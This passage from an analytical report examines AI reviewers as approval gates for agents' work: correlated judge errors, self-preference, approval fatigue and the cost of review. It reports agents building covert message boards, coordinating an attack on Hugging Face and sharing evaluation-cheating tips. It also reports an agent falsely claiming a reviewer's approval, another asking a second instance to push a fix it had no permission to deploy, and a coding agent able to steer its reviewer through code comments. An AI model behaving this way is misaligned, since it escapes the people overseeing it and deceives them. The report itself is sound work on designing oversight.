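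This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the same measure as the 60% in the calculation. If a reviewer is wrong on half of the questions the maker gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it shares 30% of the maker's errors.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on HELM, agreement was more strongly associated with accuracy. Agreement there was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. The supplier's name can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

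Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models will agree on most questions whether or not their errors are related. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of questions. If the real figure is 94%, the standard measure of overlap is:

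(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. In this example, each model also misses 70% of the questions the other misses, compared with 10% by chance. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answers the models favoured and how strongly. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by ability, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that overlap rose with ability.

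The models in both studies are now old, and they were answering questions rather than reviewing answers. It can be easier to spot a mistake than to avoid making one. More recent studies have tested models as judges and found the same problem.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges on a panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these 51 cases, the judges reported a contradiction that was not there.

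The paper works out how many independent judges the panel is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the formula is:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten open-weight judges, whose errors were less correlated, at 3.51. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

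A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Letting any single reviewer block an action could make use of this, but it would also block every good action that a reviewer wrongly objected to.

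### Two reviews of the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment closer to what happens at a gate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, divided equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each piece. The same model and three models from Google and OpenAI carried out 900 reviews in total.

The table shows how many of the 150 planted errors they found in the first round, when they saw only the finished work.

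| Reviews | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by the same model in a fresh session | 56 | 37.3% |
| One by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42.7% |
| Two by the same model in fresh sessions | 64 | 42.7% |
| One by each model | 85 | 56.7% |

A second review by the same model found 8 errors beyond the first 56, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. The two models still missed more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have found about 64% of the errors.

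GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82 on the same work, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better than the model that had written the work.

The type of work also seemed to matter. GPT-5.4 did much better than the same-model reviewer on tutorials, but the same-model reviewer did slightly better on code, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. If the result for code holds up, it weakens the case for using a different model to review code, which is where companies most often use agents to review agents.

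The absolute figures are uncertain. The same-model reviewer found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds, and the table shows its best round. All the work was in Korean, and Song used software to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors without checking the matches by hand. The comparison between pairs is more reliable, because across the rounds the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the same-model pairs found 30% to 43%. But even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, which would be a poor result for a gate that releases payments.

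### Whether reviewers favour work like their own

Self-preference is the tendency of a model judge to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested models on news summaries and found that those better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the early evidence that models favour their own answers was flawed. A judge that got a question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell right from wrong on that question, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, and replaced the judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models. If the judge votes for its own wrong answers more often than for the replacements, the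 difference should be real favouritism.

Across the studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for it. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

This is not reassuring for a company that uses one model to review another. If a reviewer approves bad work because it can't solve the problem itself, it will approve the same bad work from any author. Replacing the reviewer with a different model of similar ability may not help.

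Some favouritism survives better tests, and it extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. No judge saw its own answers, because a larger or smaller model represented its family. They compared how much support the same answers got from different judges, because Qwen's answers were the best and a Qwen judge's preference for them would not by itself show favouritism.

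The obvious method showed a bias of 16 percentage points in Qwen's judge towards its own family, and almost none in Yi's. The corrected method showed a bias of 7.6 points in both. The average across the four families was 6.7 points, and it remained when the researchers accounted for people's opinions of the answers.

Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, but that does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

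Removing the author's name from the work is an obvious safeguard, but studies disagree about how much it helps:

- In Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false.
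- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, and in the direction of less bias.

The most likely explanation is that the medical judges were reading text, which carries its author's style even without a name, while the judges in the study by Chae and colleagues were rating selections, which reveal much less about who made them. Code and written justifications also have a style, so anonymity will probably not remove all favouritism from a code review. Leaving out the author's identity is still worthwhile, because a label alone can shift a score.

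Favouritism is probably a smaller problem for a gate than shared mistakes. In most of these studies, judges chose between answers or ranked them, so a slight preference could decide the result. A reviewer at a gate decides whether one action is acceptable, so a slight preference should matter mainly in borderline cases, and the billing fix is not borderline for a reviewer that has read the contract.

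### Agents that found a way to talk

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case of unplanned communication between agents. In May 2026, during training, an agent meant to work alone left a note in an internal software repository, asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Others found they could write there too, and the repository became a message board. In July, agents taking a security test used the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An independent investigation by Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

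OpenAI believes the habit began with training in which agents were allowed to work together, and then carried over to settings where they were not. A note often started as an agent's reminder to itself. Another agent would find it and realise that agents could communicate there.

The agents also took on one another's goals. Some stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. In one case, an agent paused after realising that it had no authority to run code on another company's system. Another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. The second agent had no authority over the first, but OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

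The agents also treated agreement as evidence. Forlini reports a related case in which an agent read on the board that others had failed at a task. It wrote "They concur impossible!" and called this "significant evidence" that its own answer would also be incomplete. If the other agents were copies of the same model, or had read the same notes, their agreement was much weaker evidence than the agent assumed. A reviewer that can see earlier reviewers' verdicts may make the same mistake.

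None of these agents was reviewing another's work, so the incident does not show that a coding agent and its reviewer would collude. The conditions were also unusual, because the models were running with reduced safeguards and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. As with the impossible tests described earlier, agents with no honest way to finish looked for a dishonest one. They sometimes ignored requests and got in the way of one another's work, so they were not acting as a single well-organised conspiracy.

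The incident does show that separate sessions can end up sharing aims that nobody gave them. Vaid's experiments also suggest this, because agents were far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. A company cannot assume that two instances are independent just because it never connected them.

### Whether agents route approvals through one another

The claim that agents can defeat segregation of duties "by routing through each other" comes from Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells risk-management software. Jing did not test this argument about how agent systems work, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

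The argument is right that a gate may accept one agent's approval of another's work, as Bashi AI's gate did. But Bashi AI's agents were following the company's own procedure, so the case does not show that agents seek such approvals to get around a gate.

There is less evidence that agents do this on their own initiative. Zhang's study of real coding sessions found agents that falsely claimed to have a review agent's approval, which is different from obtaining it. In a trial by Jing, the gate blocked an agent's action, and the agent asked once for wider access. Nobody was available to grant it, and the action did not happen. A single trial is weak evidence of how often agents would turn to another agent if one were available.

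The argument fails where the gate requires approval from a party the agent doesn't direct, such as the model reviewers that Chen and colleagues examined in Codex and Gemini CLI. Routing isn't possible in those products because the agent can't replace the built-in reviewer with a more agreeable one. The agent can still try to persuade the reviewer, or benefit from a mistake that it and the reviewer both make.

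Kovrr describes a different problem, in which several agents with modest permissions together do something none of them could do alone. For example, one agent may read customer records and write summaries to a shared folder, and another may email files from that folder to outside partners. Customer data could then leave the company even though neither agent has permission to both read customer records and email outsiders. Neither agent has approved anything improperly, so stricter rules about approvals would not help. The company would need to track where the data came from and check this before the second agent sends it.

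The claim therefore holds for gates that count approvals without checking who directs the approver, but not for agents in general. A company can test its gate by having an agent start a subagent and seeing whether the subagent's approval opens it.

### Which remedies reach which failures

Using a reviewer from another model family addresses both shared mistakes and favouritism. Song's mixed pairs are the best evidence for this, although they don't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a better one. The studies of judging panels suggest that the gain is limited, because models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. If changing family cut the shared errors in the earlier calculation from 60% to 40%, 2.3% of all actions would still be bad ones that pass review, and the chance of at least one in 100 actions would be 90%. A weak reviewer from another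 family may be worse than a strong one from the same family, so a company should compare candidates on its own past errors.

Withholding the coding agent's reasoning should make the reviewer harder to persuade, but the measured benefits are small. In Song's experiment, a model reviewing its own work scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The difference could be due to chance. Kodathala and colleagues also found that hiding the agent's explanation made almost no difference once the reviewer could see the action. The precaution is easy to take, and it may matter more with an agent that is trying to mislead.

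The reviewer should still get the requirements. Song found that two weaker reviewers did slightly better without the original request, while the strongest did not, but the differences were small and depended on how Song scored failed sessions. Without the contract, no reviewer can tell that dividing by 30 is wrong. The reviewer should get the contract from the company's files, because the agent's summary may contain the same misreading.

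Closing channels between agents can prevent only the failures that depend on contact, and it is hard to do thoroughly because any place that two agents can reach and one can write to may become a channel. OpenAI cleared the message board when it rebuilt the repository in early July, but agents had set up another by 8 July. Forlini also reports a case in which agents that could not read one another's local files uploaded the files to public websites, against their instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a public wiki, where they shared tips on cheating in evaluations.

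A reviewer is easier to isolate than a coding agent because it needs less access. A company can start a new reviewer for each change, give it only the change and the requirements, and let it return only a verdict with reasons. The coding agent will always have one way to influence the reviewer, because the reviewer has to read its work. For example, the agent could use a comment in the code to tell the reviewer what to conclude.

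Rule-based gates avoid all four failures at the moment of decision, because a fixed rule has no aims, receives no messages and has no preference for familiar work. A gate can refuse an approval from any agent that the requester started, which deals with the routing problem. It can also require the billing code to reproduce ten bills that a person has worked out from the contract, which would have caught the division by 30. But it can check only what somebody can write down in advance, so it can't judge whether an unfamiliar change is sensible.

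Jing argues that rules and model reviewers have different weaknesses. Rules can miss a dangerous command written in an unusual way, which a model may recognise. A model may approve a dangerous command because of wording that sounds like permission, which has no effect on a rule. It therefore seems sensible to use both and let the model add objections but not overrule the rules, though Jing did not test this combination.

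Human sampling is the only one of these remedies that measures how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the coding agent's. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers, since a judge's error rate on one model's work may not apply to another's. In the earlier calculation, a person checking randomly chosen approvals would expect to find about three bad actions per 100 if the reviewer shared 60% of the agent's errors, but only about one per 200 if the reviewer were independent. A company could therefore tell which case it is in after a few days of checking.

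The person has to work from the contract or some other outside source, or the sample will only show whether people find the agent's work plausible. People are imperfect judges too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, although it is easier to settle whether a bill contains an error than which of two answers is better. Sampling also happens after the action, so it can reveal that a reviewer has been letting bad payments through but cannot stop the ones already made.

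## What separation costs

A separate check takes time and attention, and the checker usually knows less about the work than whoever did it. If the billing company had required another engineer to approve the agent's fix, that engineer would have had to stop other work and look up a contract that Dana may have known well, while the fix waited. A model reviewer adds computing costs. Gates also refuse some legitimate work. Jing's final system refused 11.1% of normal tasks.

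### Approvals that nobody reads

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. But Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading because of approval fatigue, where people who face a stream of requests stop paying attention to them.

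Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

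Anthropic sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The 89% figure also does not measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The nearest figure comes from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a refusal.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off permission checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A sandbox is a safer way to avoid prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure it for each new capability.

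### Longer queues and larger changes

DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, studied approval processes in the 2010s, before software companies had coding agents. Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered software more slowly, and their changes failed no less often. They recommended review by a colleague combined with automated tests. The surveys cannot prove that outside approval caused the delays, but they suggest that a reviewer far from the work does little to prevent failures.

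Agents have also lengthened the wait for colleagues to review code. *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a software analytics company. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review time rose by 441.5% and the wait for a first review roughly doubled. Developers also merged considerably more changes, so each reviewer probably had more to read.

At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company began enforcing its gate. Manji doesn't attribute this increase to the gate, because the company also changed its tests, started merging changes one at a time and worked through a backlog. Merges per week rose from 45.4 to 128.8 over the same period, despite the longer wait.

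Individual changes have grown as well. Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that the median pull request nearly doubled in size at organisations with at least 1,000 pull requests in each period. Engineers also report that AI-written code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

Where code owners must approve every change, the reviewing often falls on a few people. Shevchenko, a conference speaker interviewed by InfoQ (2026), said that when only a few engineers are owners, they spend almost all their time reviewing AI-generated changes from everyone else.

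Review agents relieve some of this pressure. Anthropic's agents take about 20 minutes on average, according to InfoQ (2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. But somebody has to deal with those comments, and on changes of more than 1,000 lines the agents raised an average of 7.5 issues.

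A reviewer that lacks context can create unnecessary work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's warning that adversarial review can be "myopic". Anthropic's engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of a system to address hypothetical concerns.

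### What L3M's restrictions and reviews cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured these costs on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works in a computer environment and automated tests grade the result. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times. In one arrangement, it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, so nothing needed review. In others, it also had a shell, which can run almost any command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the shell commands in two of those arrangements.

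The last three columns are averages for successful attempts:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell, first review setting | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M with a shell, second review setting | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
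| L3M with limited tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |

With limited tools, the agent solved about two-thirds as many tasks as it did with an unreviewed shell. Eisenach and colleagues call this promising. The agent was also less reliable, with 18 successful attempts compared with 34 using the shell. The gap of about five tasks is too small to estimate precisely how much limiting the tools reduces performance.

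Review did not significantly change the number of tasks solved. Over all attempts, it increased model calls by about 85% and tokens by 50%, though the reviewer was a cheaper model than the agent. Reviewed commands took a median of 8.6 seconds longer.

The reviewer and the agent failed to agree on 2.4% of reviewed commands, and L3M would normally refer those commands to a person. Judging by the extra model calls, the reviewer checked roughly 20 commands per successful attempt, so a person would answer about one question for every two tasks. Asking a person about every shell command would mean about 40 questions for the same two tasks.

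Terminal-Bench grades only whether the agent completed the task, so the results do not show how much harm the reviews prevented. L3M is also an untuned first version, which may explain why it solved fewer tasks than Claude Code even with an unreviewed shell.

### Teams too small to divide the work

A large company can have different people approve changes, merge them and control the rules. Bashi AI had three engineers, and the lead's account could do all three. During the two weeks of enforcement, the other two engineers' accounts approved 185 changes that the lead's account had opened, while the engineers were also producing their own changes.

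If every change needs one reviewer, the average engineer has to review as many changes as they produce, whatever the size of the team. The requirement is harder on small teams because they have fewer substitute reviewers. When one of three engineers is on holiday, each of the others has only one possible reviewer, and if that person is busy, the work stops or someone bypasses the review requirement.

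A company with one engineer cannot meet a two-person rule. andoor, a small software firm, argues that GitHub should offer a workable option for repositories with a single engineer, and that AI reviewers deserve serious consideration as legitimate approvers. An AI reviewer could catch mistakes, but it would not be a second party if the engineer's coding agent could change the reviewer's instructions.

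Even a lone engineer can keep an agent from approving its own work. The agent can propose changes from its own account, and the engineer can approve them with a key on a phone that the agent cannot use. This takes a few moments per change and doesn't require another employee.

Where a company cannot fully separate duties, it can use compensating controls, such as checking a sample of approvals afterwards. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes several that Anthropic uses alongside its gates:

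- A central security system logs every automated approval, tool call and message between agents.
- People review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes.
- New AI reviewers can only post comments for people to approve until they have earned trust, and staff test them by trying to insert malicious changes.

A small company can copy the first two cheaply by sending its logs to an outside service through an account that its agents cannot use to edit or delete records. A log that agents can edit is much weaker evidence. At Bashi AI, agents helped write the change log that wrongly listed four merges as having passed their tests.

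Sampling works less well for small teams because they have fewer approvals to sample. If 1% of approvals are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one bad approval (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63). A sample of 300 raises the chance to 95%, but a company that makes 50 changes a week would take six weeks to reach 300, even if someone checked every approval. It would do better to check its riskiest changes first than to sample at random.

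### The case for letting agents approve routine work

Some companies now produce more code than their employees can read. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The higher figure seems to describe an unusually busy day, because Anthropic's chart, which Willison reproduces, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. If reading a change takes five minutes, reading 30,000 takes 2,500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 300 people.

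If every code change required human approval, people would approve many changes without reading the code. Those approvals would be worthless as a check, and anyone reading the record would wrongly think that someone had looked. If an agent approved the changes openly, the record would at least be accurate.

Companies can also test changes after merging them. According to Manji, Anthropic has moved its automated testing to after the merge and before deployment, so a bad change can reach the main branch without reaching customers. However, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that Claude Code has its own repository, where required checks still run before the merge. A classifier there decides whether zero, one or two people must approve a change, and changes to some files always need a person's approval.

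From June to September, the number of pull requests that the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but Anthropic also released several new models in that period, which may have written better code. The total number of reversals could still have risen, since twice as many merges with a 40% lower reversal rate would mean 20% more reversals.

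Other companies have made similar choices. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers to approve clean changes and block those with serious problems. At the software company Intercom, AI approves more than 19% of pull requests without a human reviewer, according to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*. Clinton reports that Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%.

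Rewind also notes that every past outage at Intercom followed a change that a person had approved. That is weak evidence against human review. If people had to approve every change at the time, any outage caused by a change would have followed a human approval, however good the reviewers were.

If people approve prompts without reading them, that is a reason to ask them fewer and better questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of these rejections may be requests for small changes, but people evidently give plans more thought than permission prompts.

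An incident at Anthropic shows why some decisions should stay with people. Clinton describes an agent that investigated faults but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance, on its own initiative, to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. If another agent's approval had been enough, the fix might have gone through. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must cover its access to other agents.

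Review also helps people understand the code they are responsible for. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, which could make it harder to recognise when an agent is wrong. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* reports that one team at the software monitoring company let review remain a bottleneck, yet maintained its speed and got better at sharing knowledge. This is one team's account of itself, but it suggests that slower review need not slow delivery.

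The case for agent approval is convincing for routine work that is easy to undo, provided the coding agent doesn't direct the reviewer. The coding agent also must not decide what counts as routine, so the risk rating should depend on facts it cannot misstate, such as which files the change affects.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an action is bad, L the loss it would cause, q the share of bad actions that a review catches and c the cost of the review. The review saves more than it costs if:

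p × q × L > c

In a hypothetical example, 1% of an agent's actions are bad. A human reviewer catches 60% of the bad actions, and each review takes two minutes at $90 an hour, or $3. A model reviewer catches 50% and costs 5 cents per review. Human review breaks even if a bad action would cost $3 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $500, and model review breaks even if it would cost $0.05 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $10.

| Action | Loss if bad | Average saving from a person's review | Average saving from a model's review | Worth reviewing? |
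|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file on a private branch | $5 | $0.03 | $0.025 | No |
| Merge a change that tests will check before release | $200 | $1.20 | $1 | By a model |
| Send a payment | $50,000 | $300 | $250 | By either |
| Delete the only copy of customer records | $1,000,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | By either |

Using both reviewers may still be worthwhile for the payment. After the model's review, 0.5% of payments are bad and undetected. Even if a person caught only 6 in 116 of those, as in Anthropic's experiment, the average saving would be about $13, which is more than the $3 cost.

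Unnecessary reviews also make useful ones less effective. If a person tired from approving hundreds of file edits caught only 13.6% of bad payments instead of 60%, the average saving per payment would fall from $300 to $68.

Refusing good actions adds to the cost. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of good actions, and each refusal costs D, the condition becomes:

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

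If the person refuses 5% of good payments and each refusal causes a delay that costs $40, the average cost of a review rises from $3 to about $5. That hardly matters for a $50,000 payment, but it would for thousands of small ones.

Gates are most valuable at irreversible steps because mistakes that can be undone cause a smaller loss (L). Suppose an engineer finds the billing agent's 30-day error before the new code has charged anyone. Reversing the change takes half an hour and costs $45. If the company has already overcharged 5,000 customers and spends $5 on handling each refund, the same mistake costs $25,000. The best place for a human gate is therefore just before the first billing run.

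A gate at that point can also catch errors from all the earlier steps. Reviewing 200 edits separately at $3 each would cost $600, while a 20-minute review of the finished change would cost $30. The reviewer may miss more errors in a large change, so the company should spend some of the saving on comparing sample bills with the contract.

Auto mode follows the same logic, since its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

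The calculation treats each action separately, so an agent could get around it, even unintentionally, by sending $50,000 as 125 payments of $400, each too small to justify a person's review. The gate therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. It should also treat sending data outside the company as irreversible, because deleting a leaked file does not remove copies other people have made.
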